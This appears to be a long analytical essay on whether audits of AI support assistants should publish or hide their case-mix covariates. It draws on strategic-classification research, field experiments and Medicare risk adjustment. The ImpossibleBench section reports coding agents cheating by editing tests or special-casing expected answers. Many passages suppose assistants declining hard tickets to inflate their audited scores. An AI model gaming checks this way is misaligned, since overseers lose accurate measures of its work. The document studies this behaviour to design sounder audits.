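These results concern a firm whose published rule already works well, like the bank with the mark of 650. An auditor who adjusts openly for every useful feature similarly has little to gain from secrecy. An auditor who can adjust for only two features out of ten is closer to the bank with the mark of 600. That auditor's published audit misses a lot of selection, so e is large, and the test may not show that secrecy would make things worse.

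Ghalme and colleagues attribute much of the damage to the firm not knowing how applicants will respond. In their analysis, a firm that can predict the applicants' guess about the rule can learn a rule to suit it, with the usual kind of accuracy guarantee. This favours publishing the covariate pool and the inclusion probabilities even if the draw stays hidden, because the auditor then has a much better idea of what the developer believes.

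### Rules that change over time

An auditor who rotates covariates hides the current list from a developer who has seen earlier ones. In *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?*, Shao, Xie and Yang (2025) analysed a similar situation. Applicants arrive one at a time, and the decision-maker can change the rule after each. Applicants know all the earlier rules but not the current one, much as students know last year's admission cutoffs.

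Each applicant estimates the current rule by taking a weighted average of the past ones. The most recent rule has weight 1, the one before it γ, the one before that γ², and so on, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Applicants respond almost entirely to the last rule if γ is close to 0, and to roughly the unweighted average of all past rules if it is close to 1. They then adopt the features within their reach that have the highest estimated chance of acceptance.

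Shao and colleagues compared the worst-case number of mistakes when applicants do and don't know the current rule. Hiding the rule can multiply the mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), which is ten when γ is 0.9. It can also multiply them by k_in, the largest number of starting points from which applicants could reach the same features. They proved that each factor is unavoidable in some circumstances and that, apart from a logarithmic term, hiding the rule cannot multiply the mistakes by more than the two factors together.

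The factor 1/(1 − γ) arises because applicants remember old rules and keep responding to them even after the decision-maker finds the right one. Mistakes continue until the new rule has been in place for about 1/(1 − γ) rounds. Shao and colleagues therefore propose an algorithm that changes the rule slowly. With γ at 0.9, it waits for twelve mistakes before each update.

The factor k_in arises because the decision-maker can't always tell which applicants have changed their features. An applicant who knows the rule and can't pass has no reason to change anything, so the decision-maker sees their true features. An applicant who is guessing at the rule may change their features and still fail, and the decision-maker can't tell which of the k_in starting points they came from. This can also happen under a published rule if applicants who can't pass change their features for no reason.

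These are worst-case bounds, so a typical decision-maker could do much better. They also apply only to deterministic learners, whose next rule follows entirely from what has happened so far. Shao and colleagues leave randomized learners as an open problem. They also assume that some rule makes no mistakes when applicants respond to it. A decision-maker that used this rule from the start could keep it hidden without making extra mistakes, so the extra mistakes come from searching for it and changing rules along the way.

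For an auditor, the result shows the risk of rotating features in a pattern. Suppose the auditor divides ten features into five pairs and uses the pairs in a fixed order. A developer who averages over many audits sees each feature checked one time in five and responds as it would to a random draw with an inclusion probability of 0.2. But a developer who notices the order knows which pair comes next and can safely select on the other eight features. Fresh random draws avoid this problem because a developer can learn the inclusion probabilities from past draws but can't use those draws to predict which features come next.

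A developer who relies on past audits also responds late to a tougher one. Suppose an auditor who has never adjusted for ticket length secretly begins to do so every time, and the penalty for selection equals the gain. Selection is no longer worthwhile once the developer estimates the chance of a length check at more than one half. If the developer averages over a long history with γ at 0.8, the estimate takes four audits to pass that threshold. With one audit a quarter, the assistant keeps declining long tickets for a year, whereas an announcement could have stopped it at once.

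Developers who experiment can cause the decision-maker to make more mistakes. Shao and colleagues show that if applicants use certain standard learning algorithms, which occasionally try options that look worse, these mistakes can grow without limit even with only two possible rules.

### Whether to reveal a random draw

A decision-maker who randomizes the rule must also choose whether to reveal the result of the draw before applicants respond or hide it until afterwards. Hutton, Melrod and Shao (2026), in *On Randomized Algorithms in Online Strategic Classification*, recommend revealing it. They rely on a result by Ahmadi and colleagues (2023) about regret, the number of mistakes beyond those of the best single rule in hindsight.

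Regret can grow in proportion to the number of applicants when the draw is hidden, in which case the excess error rate does not shrink to zero. Revealing the draw allows the algorithm of Hutton and colleagues to limit regret to growing at most with the square root of the number of applicants. With a hundred times as many applicants, this bound is ten times as large, so the bound on excess errors per applicant falls to a tenth.

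Announcing the draw of covariates before a case-mix audit would be a mistake, although the above may seem to recommend it. In the protocol of Hutton and colleagues, the decision-maker first sets the odds of using each rule. An adversary then picks the next applicant, knowing the odds but not the result of the draw. The applicant sees the chosen rule before responding. The randomness is meant to keep the adversary from picking an applicant whom the rule is sure to misjudge, not to surprise the applicant.

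In an audit, the developer needs to be uncertain about the draw. If the auditor announces it before the tickets arrive, it becomes a published list for that audit, and the developer can select on every other feature. Low regret would not be very reassuring either, because regret compares performance with the best single rule that everyone knows. If the auditor can check only two features at a time, even the best published list leaves most of the selection in place.

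### Telling part of the truth

A decision-maker can reveal part of a rule instead of hiding or disclosing all of it. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) lets the decision-maker say something true but incomplete, for example that a job interview will include questions about binary trees. Applicants start with shared beliefs about which rules are likely, discard the rules that the announcement excludes, and then do whatever maximises their expected gain.

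In one of their examples, test scores are spread evenly between 0 and 2, and only people with a true score of at least 1.9 are qualified. Passing is worth 1, and raising a test score takes effort equal in value to the number of points added. If the pass mark is published, the best choice is 2. Everyone with a true score above 1 then benefits from raising their test score to 2, so the 45% of applicants between 1 and 1.9 pass when they shouldn't, and accuracy is 55%.

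Now suppose applicants know only that the mark is either 1.8 or 2, and think there is a 90% chance that it is 1.8. Going from 1.8 to 2 costs 0.2 and raises the chance of passing by only 0.1, so unqualified applicants stop short of 2. Qualified applicants are already at 1.9 or above, so reaching 2 costs them at most 0.1. The real mark is 2, so only qualified applicants pass, and accuracy is 100%.

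The example shows that partial disclosure can beat full disclosure, but it doesn't show any benefit from the announcement. Applicants already believed that the mark was either 1.8 or 2, so the decision-maker could have said nothing, with the same result. Silence would also work equally well in another example, in which accuracy rises from two-thirds to 100%. The gain in the pass-mark example also depends on applicants being badly wrong, since they give the real mark only a 10% chance. A developer who goes through the same audit many times is unlikely to stay that wrong.

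An announcement can still do better than silence in an audit, for example when the penalty is too small to protect all ten features and the auditor draws from an announced group of seven. But Cohen and colleagues prove that finding the best announcement is NP-hard for arbitrary beliefs, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist.

### Publishing several rules and using one

In *Ambiguous Strategic Classification*, Hikri and Rosenfeld (2026) model a decision-maker who publishes a set of k possible rules and privately chooses which to use. Their example is a firm that announces a coding interview on either problem-solving or algorithms, but not both. Candidates know the possible rules but not their probabilities. Hikri and Rosenfeld assume that candidates plan for the worst case, so they make an effort only if it guarantees success under every rule in the set.

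Adding rules to the set shrinks the range of features they all accept. Some people who could have satisfied the real rule can't also satisfy the others, so they do nothing and fail. The decision-maker tries to choose the additional rules so that most of these people are unqualified. If each rule is a straight line through the data, several rules together can create a boundary with corners between those who end up passing and those who don't. The result can be more accurate than any single straight-line rule would be if nobody gamed it.

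Hikri and Rosenfeld first tested this on synthetic data with simulated users.

| Published rules | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One, trained as if nobody would game it | 62.9% |
| One, trained to withstand gaming (k = 1) | 88.4% |
| Two (k = 2) | 94.5% |
| Three (k = 3) | 99.2% |

The improvement is large, but the data suited the method. Hikri and Rosenfeld drew the true boundary with a few straight lines, so a few straight-line rules could reproduce it almost exactly. They also explain the errors at k = 1 inconsistently, attributing them to the rejection of qualified users in the main text but to the acceptance of unqualified ones in an appendix.

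The task in the test on real data was to predict from census-type records whether people in Alabama had jobs. The decision-maker created ambiguity by publishing a range for each feature's weight instead of a list of rules, and a regulator limited how wide the ranges could be. The users' responses were again simulated.

Under a very tight limit, the method did no better than a simple baseline, which trained a rule for full disclosure and added the ranges afterwards. As the limit loosened, the method became more accurate and then levelled off, after which it no longer used all the ambiguity the regulator allowed. The baseline's accuracy meanwhile fell to 50%, which is chance level on these data. An auditor should be cautious about taking a formula designed for publication and making it vague.

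Hikri and Rosenfeld also measure how ambiguity affects honest users. Their measure, the social burden, is the average cost for qualified people to ensure that they pass under every rule in the set. Adding rules to an existing set can only raise this burden or leave it unchanged, but the burden can fall if the decision-maker also redesigns the rules. In tests on normally distributed data, it first fell as k increased and then rose moderately. On the employment data, it was generally much lower than under the baseline, although equally accurate rules could impose very different burdens.

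In an audit, this burden would fall on honest developers who want to be certain of a good result. If the auditor publishes a single list of two covariates, a developer can check in advance that its attempted tickets resemble the incoming ones on those two features, but if there are five possible lists covering ten features, it has to check all ten. That may be difficult for a small developer, or for one whose assistant has a good reason to decline certain kinds of ticket.

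### Beliefs and attitudes to risk

The papers disagree about hiding a rule largely because they make different assumptions about what agents believe and how they handle uncertainty. Podimata notes that no model of partial information has become standard.

Suppose an auditor publishes five lists of two covariates each, with no overlap, and checks one list at random. Ticket length is on one of the lists, and selecting on it is worth 20 points. The auditor always catches selection on a covariate it checks.

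| How the developer decides | Similar assumption | Penalty needed to deter selection on length |
|---|---|---|
| Treats one guess as certain, and the guess omits length | Ghalme and colleagues | No penalty is enough |
| Goes by a long average of past lists | Shao and colleagues | More than 80 points |
| Weighs each list by its true probability | Cohen and colleagues | More than 80 points |
| Plans for the worst list | Hikri and Rosenfeld | Any penalty at all |

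Much of the damage in the bank example also occurs because applicants treat their guesses as certain. An applicant who guesses 649 but knows the guess could be slightly off would aim a little higher. If everyone added a five-point margin and aimed for 654, the bank would wrongly reject only the good borrowers between 600 and 604. They make up 1.3% of applicants, whereas the bank wrongly rejects 16.7% when nobody leaves a margin.

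A developer who can compare its guesses with a series of audit scores is unlikely to stay certain of a wrong guess. A very cautious developer might plausibly plan for the worst, and Hikri and Rosenfeld say that their approach suits people who will work to guarantee success rather than rely on favourable odds. For a risk-neutral system or developer, the accuracy gains from publishing several rules are not good evidence that a hidden draw will work.

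All of these papers use hypothetical or simulated users, whereas a field experiment in Kenya tested how real people respond. Until an auditor has similar evidence about its own developers, it is safer to set the penalty on the assumption that they will act on their expected payoff.

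## Controlled experiments on disclosed and hidden criteria

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) measured how people respond when they know a decision rule and when they have to guess it. Their field experiment in Kenya imitated digital lenders, which decide on small loans based on how applicants use their phones. Secrecy gives these lenders only partial protection. The paper cites a Bloomberg report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to study one lender's approvals for several months, then took $30,000 in one day and disappeared.

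### A phone app that paid for a profile

Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that paid people directly. It recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, such as the number of calls and texts. The participants were 1,557 adults who owned smartphones and could travel to a research centre in Nairobi. Each week the app set them a challenge, and they had to accept it before seeing its terms. This kept people from opting out of the challenges they liked least, but they could still fail to upload their data afterwards.

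In some weeks the app paid a flat amount whatever people did, so the researchers could record ordinary phone use. In others it paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. In the final weeks, the researchers tested complete decision rules. A participant might be offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if the app classified them as a high earner, and other offers rewarded people for being classified as intelligent or good with technology.

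The app calculated these payments with a formula that used at most three features, such as calls made and texts sent. The researchers randomly assigned some participants to see only the offer, and others to also see the formula and try out different amounts of phone use on a calculator. They also chose at random between a standard formula, fitted to ordinary phone use, and a manipulation-aware one, which accounted for how people would change their behaviour.

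They judged a formula by comparing each person's payment under it with the correct payment for that person's real income or other characteristic. The error is the square root of the average squared difference, in dollars.

### What disclosure cost

| Formula | Error when hidden | Error when disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | $3.78 | $4.64 |
| Manipulation-aware | $3.71 | $4.13 |

Disclosing the standard formula raised its error by 23% (standard error 5.9 percentage points). Replacing a hidden standard formula with a disclosed aware formula would raise the error by only 9.3% (standard error 4.2 points). *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, put this second increase at about 8%.

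The 9.3% figure compares two different formulas. For the aware formula alone, disclosure raised error by 11%, so secrecy helped even when the formula accounted for manipulation. Ghalme and colleagues would call this a negative price of opacity.

Secrecy helped because participants guessed the formulas badly. The standard formula for income rewarded outgoing calls and deducted money for outgoing texts. People who had to guess it made slightly fewer calls and sent more texts on average, though the changes were too small to distinguish from chance. Across all complete formulas, 75% of the estimated changes in behaviour went in the rewarded direction when participants could see the formula, compared with 39% when they couldn't.

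These conditions favored secrecy. Each challenge lasted a week, and nobody got a hidden challenge for a characteristic after seeing a formula for it. A developer scored on the same hidden list of covariates every quarter has much more information to learn from.

The experiment also tested ignorance rather than a random draw with published odds, because nobody told the participants which formulas were possible or how likely each one was. In Björkegren and colleagues' model, people are risk-neutral, so if they knew the odds they would respond to the average formula as though it were the real one. An auditor who publishes the covariate pool and the inclusion probabilities therefore can't count on the bad guesses that protected the hidden formulas in Kenya.

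It is also hard to infer from this experiment how large the effect would be in an audit. Phone use explained only about 3% of the variation between people in income and in intelligence. Paying everyone the same amount would therefore have raised the error by less than 2% for these characteristics, so some of the disclosed formulas probably did worse than a flat payment. An auditor's covariates can be much better predictors, as length is in the ticket example. The researchers also favoured characteristics for which the standard and aware formulas clearly differed, which they acknowledge tends to select formulas that are sensitive to manipulation.

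Secrecy looks less useful in one check, where hiding the formula didn't reduce error. The app had earlier paid many participants for single behaviours that later appeared in the complete formulas. The online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026) also reports results without those participants. The standard formula then had an error of $5.12 when hidden and $4.68 when disclosed, and the aware formula had errors of $4.41 and $4.11.

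This reversal could easily be due to chance, because the hidden standard formula's error has a standard error of $0.45. The increase from $3.78 to $5.12 is also odd. The check drops only 189 of the 1,344 weekly observations, and if every observation counted equally, the remaining ones would have more total squared error than the full set, which is impossible. The appendix seems to average over formulas, so a few formulas with very few remaining participants may explain the increase. The aware formula's advantage under disclosure is about the same size in both samples.

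### How the aware formula works

The researchers used the weeks in which the app paid for a single behaviour to estimate how hard each feature is to change. In their model, moving a feature by d units costs a person ½cd², so a person who earns β cents per unit changes it by β/c. A low c means the feature is easy to manipulate. The estimates imply the following responses to a reward of one cent per unit.

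| Behaviour | Estimated cost c | Extra units per week |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts received | 0.037 | 27 |
| Evening texts, sent or received | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

A standard formula treats people's behaviour as fixed. With a single feature, the aware formula instead chooses a constant α and a weight β to minimise the average of

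(y − α − β(x + β/c))²,

where y is the ideal payment and x is the person's natural level of the feature. The term β/c is the manipulation that the formula itself will cause.

If everyone manipulated a feature by the same amount, the decision-maker could subtract that amount. Differences between people cause the damage, because the formula then counts skill at gaming as evidence of the characteristic it is meant to predict. In Kenya, people at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as people at the 10th.

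A small example shows why a formula should rely less on a manipulable feature without necessarily dropping it. Suppose a person's ideal payment equals their natural level of some feature, which has a variance of 1. Whatever their natural level, half of all people never change their behaviour, and the other half raise the feature by 2.8 units for each unit of weight that the formula puts on it. After the decision-maker subtracts the average effect, the average squared error is about

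(1 − β)² + 2β⁴.

The first part of the error comes from underusing a good predictor, and the second comes from manipulation. Full weight gives an error of 2, ignoring the feature gives 1, and half weight gives the lowest error, 0.375.

The income formulas followed this pattern. The standard one paid 0.63 cents for each outgoing call, deducted 0.40 cents for each outgoing text and paid 0.07 cents for each incoming text. The aware formula paid nearly as much for calls (0.54 cents) but deducted only 0.11 cents for each outgoing text. It also replaced incoming texts with evening texts, which are harder to manipulate.

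When participants could see the formulas, the aware ones had 11% less error than the standard ones across all the characteristics, and the difference is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The model was much better at choosing formulas than at predicting the size of their errors. It predicted an error of $7.78 for the disclosed standard formulas, but the actual error was $4.64.

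Fairly rough estimates of the costs may therefore be good enough. The researchers asked 171 people, mostly online survey workers, to guess how much Kenyans would change each behaviour for money. The resulting estimates correlated at only 0.30 with the measured costs. In simulations, an income formula built on the guesses still achieved about four-fifths of the improvement from using the measured costs, but the guesses made no difference for intelligence.

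### Refitting a formula after each round

Many firms keep their formula secret and refit it as behaviour changes, which resembles rotation. Björkegren and colleagues simulated this with people who fully understand each new formula, using numbers chosen to show how badly refitting can go. The standard formula had an average squared error of 0.25 on the data used to fit it, and about 4,200 once people responded. Refitting it to their new behaviour cut the error to about 1,500, but the next refit raised it to about 4,200 again, and the error kept alternating between these levels. The aware formula's error was about 7.

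Simulations that used the Kenyan estimates gave milder results. Refitting came close to the aware formula after about four rounds and then worsened, slightly for income and more for intelligence.

An auditor who always adjusts for the feature that systems selected on last time could fall into the same cycle. For example, if assistants avoid long tickets in the spring, the auditor adjusts for length in the summer. The assistants then start choosing tickets without attachments, so the auditor adjusts for attachments instead in the autumn, and the assistants go back to choosing short tickets.

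### Manipulation and selection need different weights

When the problem is false records, an auditor can give less weight to features that are easy to change instead of using secrecy. For example, if a support assistant's operator fills in the topic of each ticket, the operator can relabel tickets with almost no effort, so the auditor has reason to rely less on topic.

The same approach would make selection worse, because the auditor needs the full adjustment for length to cancel the gain from attempting only short tickets. If the auditor gave length half its proper weight, the expected success rate for the short tickets would be 80% instead of 90%, and the assistant's adjusted score would be 90 ÷ 80 × 70, or about 79%, instead of the correct 70%. When systems can both falsify a covariate and select on it, reducing its weight therefore helps with the first problem but worsens the second.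 The auditor can avoid this tradeoff by measuring the covariate independently. An auditor who counts the words in the original tickets can safely give length its full weight.

The method behind the aware formula is more useful to a case-mix auditor than the formula itself. The app paid for one behaviour at a time. An auditor could similarly reward test systems on a score that omits one covariate at a time and measure how far their choice of tickets shifts. The increase in each system's score would estimate how much it can gain from that covariate, which the auditor needs to know to set the inclusion probabilities and the penalty.

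### Extra questions in an Indonesian census

People can change what they report without changing what they do. Governments in many developing countries can't observe household income reliably, so they use a census of possessions to decide who qualifies for aid. In *The (Lack Of) Distortionary Effects of Proxy-Means Tests*, Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues tested whether asking about a possession changes what people own or what they admit to owning. In randomly selected provinces, the Indonesian government added questions about flat-screen televisions and mobile phone SIM cards to a census of 25 million households.

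Björkegren and colleagues found that households in those provinces reported 16% fewer televisions in a separate survey six months later. The difference then faded, and television sales didn't change, so it seems that people concealed televisions rather than giving them up. The questions about SIM cards had no effect on reported or actual ownership. The 16% comes from the later survey, so it doesn't directly measure how many households gave false answers in the census itself.

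Banerjee and colleagues used sales records to distinguish concealment from a real change in ownership. Similarly, an auditor can recount the words in the original tickets to distinguish a false log from selection.

The households knew only which questions the census asked, while the local officials in Colombia learned the eligibility formula itself, but knowing the questions was enough for some households to change their answers. Similarly, an auditor who asks an operator to start recording ticket length reveals that length may be in the audit. To keep a draw hidden, the auditor has to collect every feature in the pool each time, or take the raw tickets and extract the features without the operator's help. Collecting every feature removes some of the savings from checking only a few, though an auditor that produces its own labels can still save by labeling only the features drawn.

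### Coding agents and hidden tests

AI agents that write software often have access to the tests that will determine their score. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) measures how often they exploit that access. Its tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by violating the instructions. The study compared three levels of access to the tests on tasks adapted from SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems.

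| Access to the tests | Cheating | Performance on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Read and edit | Agents can cheat by any route | The starting point for comparison |
| Read only | Agents can't edit the tests but can cheat in other ways | Recovers from the loss under hidden tests |
| Hidden | Successful cheating falls to nearly zero | Falls |

Read-only access worked particularly well against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which mainly cheated by changing the tests. Read-only access didn't stop special-casing, in which an agent writes code that gives the expected answer only for the inputs in the test. The researchers recommend hiding the tests or making them read-only where possible.

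The near-zero rate partly follows from the design. When passing a test requires an answer that contradicts the instructions, an agent that can't see the test has little reason to give that answer. The result is therefore good evidence that hiding a check removes an opportunity to cheat, but it doesn't show that hiding the check makes the agent less willing to cheat.

Editing a test is similar to falsifying an audit log, and making tests read-only is similar to preventing the operator from changing the log. Special-casing is closer to selection, because the agent leaves the check unchanged and performs well only on what it covers. So a case-mix audit with trustworthy records and a published list of two covariates has the same weakness as read-only tests.

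Losing legitimate performance is less of a worry when an audit hides its covariates than when a coding task hides its tests. Tests probably help an honest coding agent by showing it what the software should do, but an honest support assistant doesn't need the list of covariates to solve a ticket.

Hiding the covariate list from an audited system is also harder than hiding a test file from a coding agent. The coding agents in this experiment read the tests while working on the task. But if a developer rewards a support assistant for a high adjusted score during training, the assistant could learn to select cases without seeing the list. An auditor who wants to keep the covariates secret therefore has to limit how often developers can get a score and how precise it is.

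### An experiment on the audit itself

None of these experiments varied the covariates of a case-mix audit. To vary them, researchers could train many copies of a support assistant to maximise their adjusted scores and let each copy decline up to half of its tickets. They could randomly assign each copy to one of four audits, using a pool of ten features, each worth 20 points to an assistant that selects on it.

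| Audit | What the developer knows |
|---|---|
| The same two features every round, published | The exact list |
| The same two features every round, secret | Only its past scores |
| A fresh random draw of two each round | The pool, the odds and its past scores |
| All ten features, published | The exact list |

The secret list would show how quickly developers work out fixed covariates from their scores, and the random draw would show how they respond when past scores reveal only the odds of the draw. Each audit would have to run for many rounds, with scores returned after each one, because a single round would repeat the conditions that favoured secrecy in the Kenyan experiment.

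The researchers should also run each audit with penalties of 60 and 100 points, because the theory predicts that the random draw deters selection only with the 100-point penalty.

A forced-attempt sample would show each assistant's true success rate. The gap between that rate and the adjusted score measures how much selection has inflated the score. The gap doesn't show which kinds of ticket each assistant avoids, so the researchers would also need to count those. Some assistants should attempt every ticket but receive an uneven mix. Their results would show how often each audit wrongly penalises an honest system and how much the score varies from draw to draw.

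If inflation has a standard deviation of 10 points between assistants, an experiment needs about 63 assistants per group for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two audits. Testing four audits at two penalty levels would need about 500 assistants. That is feasible with small models and automated training, but hardly with companies. A smaller trial with companies would still be worth running, because companies may fear a rare, large penalty more than trained systems do.

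## Records of published, hidden and unpredictable audits

Without a trial involving real companies, the best evidence on how organisations respond to audits comes from checks that governments already run. The evidence is clearest for published formulas, because researchers know what the formula rewards and can look for a response.

### Medicare Advantage before and after 2004

Older Americans can get their Medicare benefits directly from the government (traditional Medicare) or from a private insurer (Medicare Advantage). The government pays the insurer a fixed amount per enrollee, based on what a formula predicts the person would cost in traditional Medicare. Insurers must accept everyone in their area who applies, but their advertising, benefits and choice of doctors affect who applies. An insurer that attracts people who cost less than predicted keeps the difference.

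The formula works like a case-mix adjustment, with predicted cost in place of the expected success rate. Until 2004 it relied mostly on demographics such as age and sex, and explained about 1% of the variation in costs. Medicare then began phasing in a formula that also included about seventy disease categories and explained 11%.

*How Does Risk Selection Respond to Risk Adjustment?* (Brown, Duggan and colleagues, 2014) examines how the new risk-adjustment formula affected enrolment. It cites research suggesting that insurers can predict at least 20% to 25% of the variation in costs, so even the new formula left insurers plenty of unaudited cues.

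Private insurers didn't report their enrollees' costs to the government, so the researchers studied people who switched from traditional Medicare to a private plan, using their medical bills from the year before the switch. The data came from a survey of about 11,000 Medicare enrollees a year between 1994 and 2006. About 1,500 people switched, and the researchers compared them with those who stayed, both before and after Medicare adopted a new formula for risk scores. They also calculated the scores the new formula would have given people in earlier years. The average risk score in their sample was about 1.1.

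| Switchers compared with stayers | Before the new formula | Change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score under the new formula | 0.305 lower | 0.106 higher |
| Spending in the year before the switch | $2,847 lower | $173 lower (could be chance) |
| Spending, given the risk score | $172 higher (could be chance) | $1,218 lower |

Selection on the features in the formula fell. Switchers still had lower risk scores than stayers, but the gap narrowed by about a third. The evidence is fairly weak (p < 0.1), but it is stronger without the 1% of people with the highest scores, for whom the new formula still underpaid.

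Selection on everything else rose by enough to cancel the improvement. Each point of risk score goes with about $9,900 of spending, so an increase of 0.106 should have made the switchers about $1,050 more expensive. But they became $1,218 cheaper than their scores predicted. Overall, the private plans attracted people who were just as cheap as before.

The new formula would have worked if insurers had kept attracting the same people, because switchers before 2004 cost about what it would have predicted. An auditor who tests a new covariate on old data can therefore find that it removes nearly all the selection, only for the selection to move elsewhere after the covariate is published.

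### How a better formula can increase overpayment

A formula that predicts costs better can still make the government pay more. Brown and colleagues give an example with three equally large groups. Healthy people cost 5, people whose cancer is in remission cost 6, and people in treatment for cancer cost 13. If Medicare pays the average of 8 for everyone, insurers try to enroll healthy people, and Medicare overpays by 3 for each. If Medicare pays 5 for a healthy person and 9.5 for anyone with cancer, insurers try to enroll people in remission, and the overpayment rises to 3.5 for each.

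The result depends on how much costs vary among people with cancer. If the two cancer groups cost 7 and 12 instead, the overpayment falls to 2.5. Real costs vary more among people with higher risk scores, so there is more to gain from finding those who cost less.

One category in the formula combined breast, prostate and colorectal cancer, even though breast cancer costs about $1,900 a year less to treat than prostate cancer. After the change, women in this category became more likely to join a private plan, but men didn't. Brown and colleagues couldn't observe how insurers attracted profitable patients, but they suggest targeted advertising as one possibility.

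They estimate that selection raised the annual overpayment by about $317 per enrollee. This figure uses death rates as a stand-in for costs, and Medicare raised its payments to all private plans during the same period. The safer conclusion, given in their abstract, is that they found no evidence of a net fall in overpayments.

An extra covariate can backfire in the same way in a support-ticket audit. Suppose an assistant solves 80% of billing tickets, 75% of simple technical tickets and 45% of other technical tickets. Tickets are split evenly between billing and technical, and half of the technical tickets are simple, so the assistant's overall success rate is 70%.

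| Minimum attempt rate | Best score, unadjusted | Best score, adjusted for topic |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80% | 87.5% |
| 50% | 80% | 77.5% |

Without adjustment, the assistant does best by attempting only billing tickets. Once the auditor adjusts for topic, the assistant does best on simple technical tickets, because the auditor expects a success rate of only 60% on technical tickets. If the assistant can decline three-quarters of its tickets, the adjustment makes the inflation worse. If it has to attempt half, there aren't enough simple technical tickets, and the adjustment reduces the inflation. A minimum attempt rate is therefore useful even when the auditor adjusts for case mix.

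Refitting the formula can also make overpayment worse. Medicare updates its formula with the costs of people in traditional Medicare. If insurers attract the least expensive patients with some disease, those who remain are more expensive, so the update raises the payment for a disease that Medicare was already overpaying for. Brown and colleagues suggest that when people with a disease start moving into private plans, Medicare could instead treat that as a sign of overpayment and cut the rate. A case-mix auditor could similarly look for groups of inputs that a system begins to favour after the list of covariates changes.

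### The dispute over what remains

Newhouse and his co-authors reached a much more favourable conclusion in *How Much Selection Is Left in Medicare Advantage?* (2015). Using a larger data set from 2001 to 2010, they found that selection fell markedly after the policy changes of the period. Those changes included limits on how often people could switch plans, so the new formula may not explain all of the decline.

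The different years may explain some of the disagreement. Medicare's payments became more generous, and an insurer paid generously for every enrollee has less reason to be choosy. According to Brown and colleagues, an insurer with no selection would have received about 108% of its enrollees' costs in traditional Medicare between 2004 and 2006, and 113% to 114% between 2007 and 2009. But they also cite a 2012 report to Congress that found nearly as much selection in 2007 and 2008 as they had found for earlier years, so the higher payments don't resolve the disagreement.

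The Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress, still finds a lot of selection. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026) projects that Medicare will spend $76 billion, or 14%, more on enrollees in private plans in 2026 than it would spend on the same people in traditional Medicare. MedPAC attributes $57 billion to selection and $22 billion to insurers recording more diagnoses. Without either effect, these enrollees would cost Medicare about $3 billion less than they would in traditional Medicare.

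Researchers at the insurer Humana have challenged MedPAC's method. In *Advancing the measurement of favorable selection in Medicare Advantage* (Bozzi, Caplan and colleagues, 2026), they estimate that selection raised payments by 4.9% to 5.8% in 2020–2022. When they tried to reproduce MedPAC's method, they got 8.2% to 8.8%.

MedPAC disagrees with Bozzi and colleagues mainly about private enrollees who never switched from traditional Medicare. Only about a third of private enrollees came from traditional Medicare with enough history for researchers to measure their earlier costs. MedPAC uses outside studies to estimate how the other two-thirds compare. Bozzi and colleagues instead used insurers' records to price the services enrollees received at traditional Medicare's rates.

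Both approaches have a weakness. MedPAC has no direct data on the costs of most private enrollees. Bozzi and colleagues have such data, but a person's costs can look low because their plan restricts care or fails to report some of it, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from selection. Humana also benefits from a low estimate. Even the low estimate puts selection at about 5% of payments, many years after Medicare added the disease categories.

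The dispute over Medicare Advantage overpayments continues. *CBO Analysis Suggests $1 Trillion in Medicare Advantage Overpayments* (Committee for Responsible Federal Budget, 2026) reports that the Congressional Budget Office projects the extra cost of Medicare Advantage, from all causes, at between 5% and 10%. A month later, MedPAC's chair defended the commission's estimate at an insurers' event (Pifer Parduhn, 2026, *MedPAC chair defends Medicare Advantage overpayment analysis at insurer lobby event*).

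The old and new formulas were both public, so the change in 2004 shows how insurers responded to a longer list of covariates. None of this evidence shows what would have happened with a secret formula.

### Random assignment in Medicaid

Selection would be much easier to estimate if the government assigned some people to plans at random. One state did this in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes. *Residual Confounding in Health Plan Performance Assessments* (Wallace and colleagues, 2022) studied about 138,000 people in five plans in one region of the state. Nearly a third had chosen their plan, and the state had randomly assigned the rest.

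The researchers measured each plan's performance on spending and several kinds of care, such as visits to primary care doctors. They did this once among the people who chose the plan and once among those the state assigned to it. If adjusting for known characteristics had removed the differences between patients, the two measurements would have agreed apart from chance. They disagreed even after detailed adjustment, so some of the apparent differences between plans came from the people who chose them.

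The randomly assigned enrollees served the same purpose as a forced-attempt sample. A plan had to cover whoever the state sent, so comparing those enrollees didn't depend on finding the right covariates. For a support assistant, the equivalent is the gap between its adjusted score and its success rate on a random sample.

The Medicaid comparison shows that such a gap doesn't prove gaming. People chose their own plans, so a plan could attract healthier people without trying to. An auditor who finds a gap can correct the score straight away but needs more evidence before imposing a penalty.

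### When the audited party keeps the records

Medicare's formula also gave insurers a reason to record more diagnoses. MedPAC estimates that risk scores for enrollees in private plans were about 14% higher in 2024 than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. Some of the extra diagnoses are fraudulent and others are real conditions that doctors in traditional Medicare had no financial reason to write down, but both kinds raise the payment.

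In response, Medicare phased in a new version of the formula between 2024 and 2026 that is less sensitive to this kind of recording. In *Exposure to the new Medicare Advantage risk adjustment model varies across insurers*, Marr, Ryan and Meyers (2026) applied both versions to 2021 data and found that the new one lowered average risk scores by 5.8%. MedPAC projects that private enrollees' risk scores in 2026 will be about 10% higher than those of similar people in traditional Medicare. Medicare also cuts every private enrollee's score by 5.9%, the legal minimum, which leaves a gap of about 4%.

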